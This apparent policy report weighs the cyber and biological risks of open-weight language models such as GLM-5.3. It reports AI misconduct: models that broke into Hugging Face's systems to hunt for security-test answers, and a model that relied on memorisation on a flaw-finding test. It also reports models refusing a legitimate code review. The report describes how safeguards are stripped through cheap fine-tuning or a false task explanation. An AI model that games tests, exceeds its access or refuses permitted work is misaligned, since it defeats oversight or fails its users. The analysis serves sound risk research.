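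A gap of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance, so the two models were about equal on this test. The 12 per cent rate is harder to interpret. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, all in Chrome's JavaScript engine, so 410 attempts works out to ten per flaw. The 50 successes could have come from as few as five flaws that the model exploits every time, or they could be spread thinly over many. In the second case, an attacker who kept trying would eventually exploit most of those flaws.

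In an assessment published on 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but judged it clearly behind the best American models, by about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the gap at six to seven months.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
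|---|---|---|---|
| Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic | ExploitBench, share of attempts that gave a complete exploit | 12% | 14% (Mythos Preview) |
| Same | 100 tasks in open-source software | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
| CAISI | ExploitBench | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| CAISI | ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |

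The ExploitBench scores look contradictory partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial progress, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits. The two also compared GLM-5.3 with different closed models, and it can be level with one from April and well behind the best one in September. Anthropic sells a competing product, but its figures are consistent with CAISI's, so its commercial interest is less troubling here.

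Open models improved quickly at this step. When UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Kimi K3 reached the top rung of the test, running any code on the target, for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it for 20 on average. Less than two months after those results, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 per cent. Japan's AI Safety Institute also judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

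Memorisation may inflate some of the scores. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports on a test by Irregular in which researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to the answer in about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what someone has changed, but this would not help it find a real flaw, because the version it remembers would contain the flaw too.

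Anthropic's sessions on real software do not have this weakness. Vonk describes one in which a researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, a smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and about $20 of computing. The researchers were experts who knew where to point the model, so a beginner might get less from it. Still, a step that costs about $20 to repeat protects far less than one that takes months in a laboratory.

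### Crossing a whole network

An exploit gets an attacker into one machine. To test what comes next, researchers build cyber ranges, simulated networks with obstacles between the starting point and the target. UK AISI / CAISI used one with about 20 machines and 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten runs. Two closed models had finished it in six and seven of ten runs, respectively.

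Small differences at each step can produce a gap this large. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attack, a model would need to succeed at each step about 93 per cent of the time to finish one run in ten, and about 98.7 per cent of the time to finish two in three. Real runs are less rigid, since a model can retry, but the calculation shows why small improvements can quickly weaken a barrier that looks strong. An open model could catch up by making fewer mistakes, without any dramatic new ability.

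Irregular based its thirteen scenarios on real incidents. The model had to choose its own route, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover when an approach failed. GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of them. Its three successes show what it can do at least once, but not how often it would succeed. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. Pogorelec reports that Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models since GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

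Unlike a real company's network, the British and American test network had no one defending it, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, and the designers had built in a route to the target. UK AISI / CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems once someone had directed it to do so and given it network access.

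Defenders could make a large difference. If they had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and shutting out the intruder at each of 32 steps, the intruder would get through all 32 about 19 per cent of the time. A model that finished 65 per cent of undefended runs would then finish about one in eight defended runs. This is a good reason not to treat range results as forecasts for a bank or a ministry.

It is less reassuring for the many small firms, schools and clinics that have nobody monitoring their networks, which are fairly similar to the test network. The tests may also understate the danger, because the model worked alone within a fixed budget, while a criminal could step in when it got stuck, or abandon a difficult target and try many easier ones.

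### Why the extra steps protect people

The many steps between a language model and harm offer some reassurance. A person who fails at one step fails altogether, and every step that involves other people or physical goods gives someone a chance to intervene. A supplier can refuse an order, a neighbour can report a smell, or a security team can notice an odd login. Victims of image models never had this protection, because a man can make fake nudes alone on his own computer.

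The steps also make remedies for open models depend less on the developers. Nobody can recall GLM-5.3, but a company can patch its software and a government can require DNA suppliers to screen orders. These measures reduce an attacker's chances at particular steps, whichever model the attacker uses. If the chance of completing the hardest step in making a biological weapon stays at 1 per cent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds can't exceed 1 per cent, however good models become at the other steps.

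Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single hard step limits most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks. He imagines criminals managing teams of hacking agents through a break-in with little effort. The formula supports his argument because gains on separate tasks multiply. If a model made each of six tasks 30 per cent more likely to succeed, success overall would become 4.8 times as likely.

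Agents also carry out the steps themselves, so a user's inability to ask good questions limits harm less than it did in earlier studies. In the computer-based biology trial, novices got less out of the models than the models could produce alone. Agents already carry out the steps in tests of cyberattacks, but in biology they still need a person or a machine to do the physical work.

### Why the extra steps delay the warning

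A long chain of steps can also hide growing danger. Suppose a thousand people a year try an attack with four steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. Suppose also that each new generation of models raises the chance of success at one more step to 50 per cent.

| Steps that models help with | Chance per attempt | Successful attacks expected per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 0.00001 |
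| One | 1 in 2 million | 0.0005 |
| Two | 1 in 40,000 | 0.025 |
| Three | 1 in 800 | 1.25 |
| Four | 1 in 16 | 62.5 |

The model generation in each row is 50 times as dangerous as the one above it. After two generations, the expected rate is still only one attack in 40 years, so anyone judging by incidents would say that the first two had done no harm. The third raises the rate to more than one a year. There was no such delay with deepfakes, because a tool that removes the need for skill harms people as soon as someone misuses it.

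The numbers are invented, and real steps would not improve so evenly. If no generation of models helped with one of the four steps, the result in the last row would never occur. But the example shows why the absence of attacks is no substitute for testing each step. A novice trial or an exploit benchmark can detect a change in the second row of the table, when nobody has been hurt yet.

The "boiling frog" problem is worse when many steps lie between the model and the harm, because small increases in the chance of success at separate steps multiply. Anyone assessing a release needs to know which steps earlier models, including those from other companies, have already made easier.

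### What the first major attack could settle

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It presents two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Stephen Casper and Max Kamachee co-wrote it, and its approach resembles their work on the deepfake supply chain. Applied to terrorism, this approach covers the part of the chain before the attacker starts work.

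The steps between a model's output and the harm give some reason to expect a cyberattack first. A model can help with nearly every step, and an attacker loses little by failing and can choose a poorly defended target. A biological attack requires the most hands-on work and would probably come later, though it could do far more damage. A chemical attack also requires materials and physical skill, but it would not spread from person to person.

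Predictions like these are useful only if investigators record enough to check them. After an attack, they would need to establish which model the attacker used, whether it was a stripped copy, which steps it helped with and how much skill the attacker already had. If a beginner had downloaded a stripped model from a popular hosting site and relied on it throughout, the attack would closely match the deepfake pattern and support Casper and Kamachee's case for controls on developers and hosts. If an experienced group had used a model to save time, measures that deter casual users would have done little to prevent the attack.

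Both novice studies compared people who had language models with people who had only the internet. That comparison measures the effect of language models in general, not the marginal risk of publishing weights, which Kapoor and colleagues want measured. To isolate that risk, researchers would need three groups: one with only the internet, one with a closed model and its safeguards on, and one with an open model whose safeguards had been removed. If the two groups with models did equally well, withholding the weights would gain little at the steps tested. If only the open-model group did much better, that would be the evidence Kapoor's side asks for.

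For those who think the media record is a poor guide to catastrophe, the most informative evidence would come from testing agents on cyber ranges with real defenders. If successive generations of agents could complete attacks on undefended networks but kept failing against a competent security team, that would show that one step is a lasting barrier. If they succeeded, the extra steps would offer much less protection than they do now.

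## What can be undone after release, and how long defenders have

If an open model turns out to help attackers through the hardest steps, its developer cannot take it back. Both sides of the dispute accept this, but "irreversible" can refer to the spread of the weights, the harm to a victim, or the change to the world afterwards. The generative media record is a good guide to the spread of the weights but a much weaker guide to the other two.

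### Copies, victims and lasting change

Weights spread in the same way whatever the model produces. On 6 September 2026, about a week after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the model's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in the past month and linked to 37 compressed versions. One company's servers may download the same file many times, so the count doesn't show how many people have the model. Still, to undo the release, Z.ai would have to find everyone who kept a copy. Users of image models defeated a much smaller removal effort when they saved the deepfake models that Civitai had banned and posted them elsewhere.

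Victims can sometimes recover from the harm. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers within ten days of NotPetya, and banks refund some victims of fraud. Nobody can reverse a death or make stolen medical records secret again. The harm from sexual deepfakes can be partly undone. The TAKE IT DOWN Act can force a platform to remove an image, but that doesn't delete the copy on a classmate's phone or restore a job the victim has lost.

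Misuse can also have lasting effects on people who were never attacked. A computer worm mostly dies out once people patch the flaw it uses, but a pathogen that spreads easily between people may never go away. Covid-19 still circulates. Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated, and that took a ten-year international campaign with a vaccine that had existed since the 1790s. Open image models have caused a milder lasting change. Teenage girls now have to assume that any photograph of them could be turned into a fake nude, and no law is likely to remove that worry soon.

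Being able to withdraw a model therefore matters most in biology, where the victims and the world may not recover, and least where people can repair the damage afterwards.

### What the developer of a closed model can take back

In *Open Technical Problems*, Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version within days. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss, whose larger version soon had more than three million downloads a month. If testers had found a similar fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but could not have forced them to.

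The Grok case shows that a company may be slow to restrict a closed model and may do so incompletely. After the wave of sexualised images began in late December 2025, xAI first limited image generation on its social network, X, to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. In mid-January the company said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still got some sexualised images, even after telling it that the people pictured did not consent. At the peak rate of 7,751 images an hour, each day of delay would have added about 186,000 images. Because access was closed, xAI could reduce the number of new images, but this did not make it any easier to remove those already in circulation.

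Governments can also cause a developer to shut off a model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for all customers worldwide. Customers were using Fable 5 again later that summer, but for a while people who had done nothing wrong lost a tool they relied on.

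A hospital or a foreign government might reasonably prefer a model that no company or state can turn off. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that open release creates a lasting risk of misuse, but it also counts it as a benefit that providers can't change or withdraw an open model once someone is using it. Whether this permanence is good or bad depends on what the model can do.

### The value of waiting

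Economists have a standard way to think about irreversible choices. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. Someone can preserve the area today and still develop it next year, but can't undo the development. If better information is on the way, the expected benefit of developing now has to cover the loss of the option to preserve the area, as well as the ordinary costs. This holds even for someone who cares only about the average result and not about risk.

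The same reasoning applies to publishing weights. This two-year example uses invented numbers. Releasing the model benefits the world by 10 units a year. There is a 2 per cent chance that the model enables a catastrophe causing 1,000 units of harm, and one year of limited access would reveal whether it does. The developer can publish now, or wait a year and publish only if the model proves safe.

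| Choice | Model is safe (98%) | Model is dangerous (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with no recall | 20 | 20 − 1,000 = −980 | 0 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Publish now, if recall were possible after a tenth of the loss | 20 | 10 − 100 = −90 | 17.8 |

Never publishing is also worth 0. A developer who asks only "publish or not?" would therefore see the two as equal and overlook the option worth 9.8. With a closed model, as the last row shows, launching at once would be much better than waiting if the developer could withdraw the model at the end of the first year, after a tenth of the loss.

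The result depends on the chance and the size of the loss. If release is worth b a year, the loss is L and its probability is p, publishing now is worth 2b − pL and waiting is worth (1 − p)b. Waiting is better when

p > b / (L − b)

With b = 10 and L = 1,000, the threshold is about 1 per cent. If the worst loss were only 100, the threshold would be about 11 per cent, so a small risk of a modest loss does not justify delay.

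The weakest assumption in the case for waiting is that limited access would reveal the danger. If a year of testing detected a dangerous model only half the time, waiting would be worth −0.1, slightly worse than publishing at once. Approved users are also a poor sample of the people a developer worries about. OpenAI could have watched its first 200 artists and researchers use DALL·E 2 for years without learning what strangers would do with a model they could retrain. Unless testers deliberately try to make the model harmful during the delay, the developer may learn very little from it.

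Test results also have to be able to change the decision to release. When Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026, it announced at the start that the delay would last two weeks. It might still have changed its plan because of what the tests found, but a delay with a fixed end is less useful than one that lasts until the developer has an answer.

### When a rival will not wait

A developer's caution achieves little if someone else is about to publish an equally capable model. OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 closed, but Stability AI published a comparable model.

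Suppose that, in the example, a rival publishes an equivalent model after a few months regardless of anyone's tests. The careful developer then can't prevent the expected loss of 20 (2 per cent of 1,000) by holding back its own model, but delaying release can still help if defenders use the time to reduce that loss. Each month of delay loses about 0.83 in benefit, so it is worthwhile only if that month's preparation removes more than about 4 per cent of the expected loss. Four months would have to remove about 17 per cent, and seven months about 29 per cent. Less benefit is lost if trusted users can already work with the model during the delay, as they usually can.

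Researchers can measure how long open models take to match closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a summer 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, matched open models with earlier closed models that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months before. On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

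CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, which it matched with Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated Barry's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 and cautioned that some models' scores come from only a few tests. They counted back from October, whereas the British institute counted from one release to the next.

| Source | Open model | Closed models it roughly matched | Gap between releases |
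|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | About 5 months |

The British institute warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In tests of exploit writing, GLM-5.3 came close to repeating it within about five months.

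Closed models have since become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra was in use by October. If the lag of four to seven months holds, somebody will publish an open model with that ability by about May 2027.

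Stable Diffusion came out a little over four months after DALL·E 2, a gap at the short end of the range for cyber today. Hardly anyone used those months to prepare. OpenAI's filters protected people only from OpenAI's own service, and the US law against sexual deepfakes came 33 months after Stable Diffusion. Four months is far too little time to pass a law, though it is enough to write a warning. Whether a similar gap is long enough for language models depends on what defenders need to do in it.

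### What defenders did with five months

Defenders can do a good deal in software. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected defenders, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. It warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". According to Fasano and colleagues, participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 gave the public a model with comparable abilities. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak.

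That is a large number, but it counts the flaws people found, not the flaws they fixed or the fixes users installed. The total number of flaws is also unknown. The serious PHP flaws that researchers reported in October were still there after six months of Glasswing, so the programme left plenty to find.

Unfixed flaws matter because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a model could find ten usable flaws in a company's software, and defenders had a 90 per cent chance of having fixed each one, independently of the others. The chance that they had fixed all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance for each flaw, it would be about 90 per cent. These odds look bad for defenders, but one fix protects everyone who installs it, an advantage that people depicted in deepfakes lack.

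Z.ai extended this window slightly with a two-week hold, during which selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code, and said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, in software including the Linux kernel. Two weeks is about a tenth of the time Glasswing's participants had already had. A browser maker can ship an update or two in that time, but a hospital that has to test each update on old equipment needs longer.

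*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in The Batch, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic chose a lasting restriction, while Z.ai chose a temporary one. Organisations must register to use the American companies' most capable hacking models. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near-frontier skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He has a commercial reason to say so, as Z.ai does to call its release a shield. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and that critics consider these harder to enforce once others have downloaded the model.

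Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in their code some time before users get it, which can guide attackers to the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to attack all six versions of the Firefox browser that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Each cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Getting the experiments to work cost more than $100,000, which a real attacker might also have to spend once. Spending about as much on Google's Chrome produced no working attack.

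Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. A fix made public just after one update could wait up to seven days for the next. With a seven-day wait, an attacker who needs no more than two days to turn the fix into an exploit would have at least five days to use it. Developers can shorten this period by keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. Ament and colleagues reported a separate flaw that the latest attacks had relied on to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

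Lambert is less alarmed by the same experiment, because an attacker still has to get people to visit the page. He also sees reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system is working. That may be right, but it describes only firms that can afford such teams.

### When defenders need an open model

Glasswing gave defenders a closed model, so it is no evidence that defence needs open ones. The July break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence, and *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) gives the details. A malicious dataset let OpenAI's models run code on one of Hugging Face's machines. The models then collected passwords and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Shen reported that they were looking for the answers to a security test. One of Hugging Face's AI tools helped raise the alarm.

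Staff first tried closed models, but these were no use for studying the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Running GLM-5.2 in-house also kept the stolen passwords in the logs within the company, which no closed service could have done, however permissive its rules.

After the incident, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety needed "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company was more cautious in its technical account. It advised other firms to choose and check, before an attack happens, a capable model that they can run themselves, and said that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Registration schemes like OpenAI's and Anthropic's could prevent refusals for firms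 that sign up in advance, but firms using those hosted models would still be sending passwords to another company during a break-in.

Andrew Ng describes a similar experience, with less at stake, in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). He asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for weaknesses in OpenWorker, an open-source program that his team had just released. One stopped early and the other tried to hand the task to a less capable model, so the team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng writes that he can see no security benefit in refusing to help people check their own code. But OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could submit the same request and claim to own the code. A provider can avoid helping that attacker only by also refusing Ng or by finding out who he is.

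Both cases involved GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and neither needed a model as good at writing attacks as GLM-5.3. Reading a log of past commands and finding mistakes in source code are different skills from building a working exploit, although training that improves one tends to improve the others. So these incidents support publishing models that are good at analysis, but they are weaker evidence on whether defenders gain from each further improvement in attack skill.

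Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models solved every time. In a similar comparison, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. At the lower prices, volunteers who maintain a small piece of software could afford to check it for security flaws. Criminals could afford to do the same, and they would also gain privacy.

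### Where defence takes longer

A gap of four to seven months is too short to develop biological defences. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and a regulator first authorised a fully tested vaccine in December, a record time of almost eleven months. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, has set a target of 100 days, but nobody has met it, and a fast outbreak could spread widely even within that time. Defenders also can't make a vaccine in advance against a pathogen that nobody has seen.

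Some biological defences, such as screening DNA orders, monitoring sewage and cleaning indoor air, work against many pathogens. They need laws, purchases and building work, which take years. A few months' warning is useful mainly to governments that have already done most of this work.

Millions of organisations, most of them small, have software to defend, while the vaccine developers and public health laboratories that would use a language model against an epidemic are fairly few and can identify themselves to a provider. They could use a closed model under a registration scheme, so publishing the weights adds less to their defence. Laboratories in countries that American companies can't or won't serve are an exception, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June shows that they have reason to want their own model.

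People shown in abuse imagery have had the least defence. A woman can't use an open image model to protect her photographs, because they contain no flaw for her to fix. Researchers have built tools that change a picture slightly so that image models handle it badly, but others have shown ways to undo the change, and the tools do nothing for pictures already online. Services such as StopNCII let a victim create a digital fingerprint of an image so that platforms can block matching copies, but only after somebody has made the image and the victim knows about it. Investigators can study an open image model to learn how to recognise its output, but so far this has done little for the people in the pictures.

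Openness is therefore most useful for defence when there are many defenders, when they can't share their data, and when a repair is quick and everyone can copy it. Software meets these conditions better than biology does, and image abuse hardly meets them. Even for software, the benefit to defenders remains unproven, because every example so far concerns a well-informed technical team.

Researchers could run GLM-5.3 on the software that Glasswing's participants examined and measure what share of the flaws it finds they had already fixed. A high share would mean that the five-month head start had worked, and a low one would mean that it had mostly been wasted. Firms that investigate break-ins could record how often a closed model refused to help, whether a registered account would have solved the problem, and whether they needed to keep the data in-house. Those records would show how much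 of the defensive benefit depends on publishing the weights.

The most informative comparison would be of how losses from attacks changed, after strong open models appeared, in organisations with security staff and in those without. If losses held steady or fell in both groups, open models would be helping defence at least as much as attack. If losses rose mainly in organisations without security staff, such as small firms, schools and clinics, open models would be benefiting people who can run them and harming those who can't.

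## How safeguards come off, and what data filtering changes

Defenders gain little from a few months' head start if users can strip an open model's safeguards as soon as it comes out. Anyone who ran Stable Diffusion could switch off its filter from the start, and Stability AI could not enforce the licence. Refusals, which most open language models rely on, can be removed too. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, though many people expect any safeguard on an open-weight language model to fail the same way.

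### The falling barrier to removing refusals

Stable Diffusion's filter was a separate program that checked finished pictures. A language model's developer instead trains the model to decline harmful requests, which changes the same weights that hold everything else it has learned. Removing the refusals therefore takes more work than switching off a filter, but still surprisingly little, because refusal training mostly affects what the model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. Jain and colleagues described the result in 2023 as a "wrapper" around abilities that a little further training can bring back.

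By the end of 2023, researchers had measured the cost of removing a model's safety training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed it from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune, with ten harmful examples and a few dollars at most. Simon Lermen and colleagues removed it from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, for under $200 on a single graphics chip. The modified model refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests. OpenAI could respond by screening the examples that customers upload, but Meta could not, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune Llama 2 on their own hardware.

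Removing safeguards from larger models costs more, but size has not prevented it so far. Researchers have removed refusals from Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Anthropic's team did the same to GLM-5.3 with about 2,200 hours of chip time, which Vonk puts at roughly $4,400. On 64 chips, that would take a day and a half. The model had refused more than 90 per cent of clearly harmful requests, and afterwards it refused between 2 and 12 per cent. Anthropic estimates that a practised team would need about 600 hours of chip time and $1,200.

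That is more than Lermen's team paid in 2023, but the resulting model is far more capable. The lower figure is close to the cost of each of this autumn's Firefox attacks, about $1,000 in computing. Only one person has to pay it, because the stripped copy can then be shared. Others had posted modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

### What the GLM-5.3 tests measured

Fasano and colleagues reported that three simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic's team tried each technique 50 times. A false explanation of the task worked 64 per cent of the time, a method that requires control over how the model runs worked 92 per cent of the time, and altering the weights worked every time.

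The comparison with Claude is limited because, as Vonk notes, only the false explanation could be tried on it, and Claude refused. Anthropic's service does not allow the method that worked 92 per cent of the time, and nobody outside the company has the weights. The two higher figures therefore show what any user can do once a developer publishes a model. The 64 per cent figure is more a result of Z.ai's training, because another developer had trained its model to resist the same trick. That figure comes from 50 attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 77 per cent.

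According to Axios, Z.ai had said it would use its two-week delay to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues nevertheless describe the release as lacking "meaningful safeguards". Vonk points out that both accounts can be true, because users could remove whatever Z.ai added. Better refusal training might have brought the 64 per cent down, which would have given some protection against casual users but little against anyone prepared to alter the weights.

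### The terrorism benchmark

In a pilot benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks the use of AI in real plots, tested how often 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, refused requests for help with terrorism. It graded nearly 2,500 answers. Two of the models were copies that someone had deliberately stripped of their safety training. One complied with 89 per cent of the requests and the other with all of them.

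Models with their safeguards intact were not reliable either. Around a third of all answers gave real help beyond what a web search would return. Models complied 17 per cent of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose, and 42 per cent when the user claimed to be a researcher asking for the same thing. In 15 per cent of cases, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. The testers asked each question once and never pressed a model that refused, so a persistent user would probably have got more help.

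Two stripped models are a small sample, and a model that complies may still give a wrong answer. But the benchmark shows that a developer can release an open model with good refusals. Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest, alongside Anthropic's Claude. Unlike with Claude, however, users can remove Falcon3's safeguards.

Open-weight models have often had few cybersecurity safeguards to remove. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's safeguards allowed exploit development and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, though GLM-5.2 may have resisted attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open models. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused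 consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without objection in the British and American tests. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated requests.

So the first lesson from the media record holds for refusals, but the problem may be worse for cyberattacks, since Stable Diffusion at least shipped with its filter on.

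### Whether stripping damages the model

Removing a model's safeguards would be less worrying if it also made the model much less capable. Anthropic's team found no drop in GLM-5.3's performance on science questions, but Tech Against Terrorism reports that removing refusals from the largest models is an uncertain process that often reduces their performance. It also reports that the stripped copies can behave quite differently from the originals.

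Science questions are also a lenient test because each answer stands alone, whereas small losses matter far more in long tasks. A model that succeeds 98.7 per cent of the time at each step of a 32-step network attack finishes about two runs in three. If stripping its safeguards lowered that success rate to 97 per cent, it would finish fewer than two in five. Tests of a stripped model should therefore include a long task as well as a quiz. Even a damaged copy could be more useful to an attacker than a better model that refuses, and whoever made the copy can keep training it.

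### What changes when the ability is missing

A refusal hides an ability that the model has, whereas filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from acquiring it. A user can undo a refusal by training the model on examples that change its behaviour, and ten have sometimes been enough. To undo filtering, the user has to find and prepare the missing material, then train the model until it learns that material. The user may not know what is missing or whether the model has learned it correctly.

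Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, but not for 1.x or, it seems, SDXL. This gave researchers a natural experiment. Kamachee and colleagues counted the derivative models on Civitai that people had tagged as sexual and compared them with the rest. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
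|---|---|---|---|
| Adult pictures filtered from training data | No | Yes | Apparently not |
| Derivative models tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models for each non-sexual one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Non-sexual models | about 76,000 | about 930 | about 28,000 |

The number of sexual models fell about 200-fold from 1.x to 2.x, but non-sexual models also fell about 80-fold. Most of the drop in sexual models therefore reflects how few people adapted 2.x for any purpose. The ratio of sexual to non-sexual models still fell by roughly 60 per cent, though other differences between the versions could explain part of that too.

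The effect of filtering is not limited to that 60 per cent, because the filter was itself a reason why people abandoned the model. Kamachee and colleagues quote one Reddit user who said so. General unpopularity also cannot explain the whole gap in explicit pictures, which was more than a thousandfold. The safest conclusion is that filtering made 2.x much less useful for sexual images, though the Civitai counts are not enough to determine by how much.

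People who wanted explicit pictures in December 2022 could also keep using 1.5 instead of training 2.x to make them. Almost everyone did, so the experiment didn't show how many would have done that training if every available model had been filtered. Some surely would have, since the missing pictures are easy to find online.

### Filtering text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment on language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of identical design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on unfiltered data and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for the others. A list of keywords cleared more than 90 per cent of documents with almost no computing, and a small classifier could then review those it flagged. The filtering took less than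 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering with harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers would have scored 46 per cent. On a harder version, in which the model did not see the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

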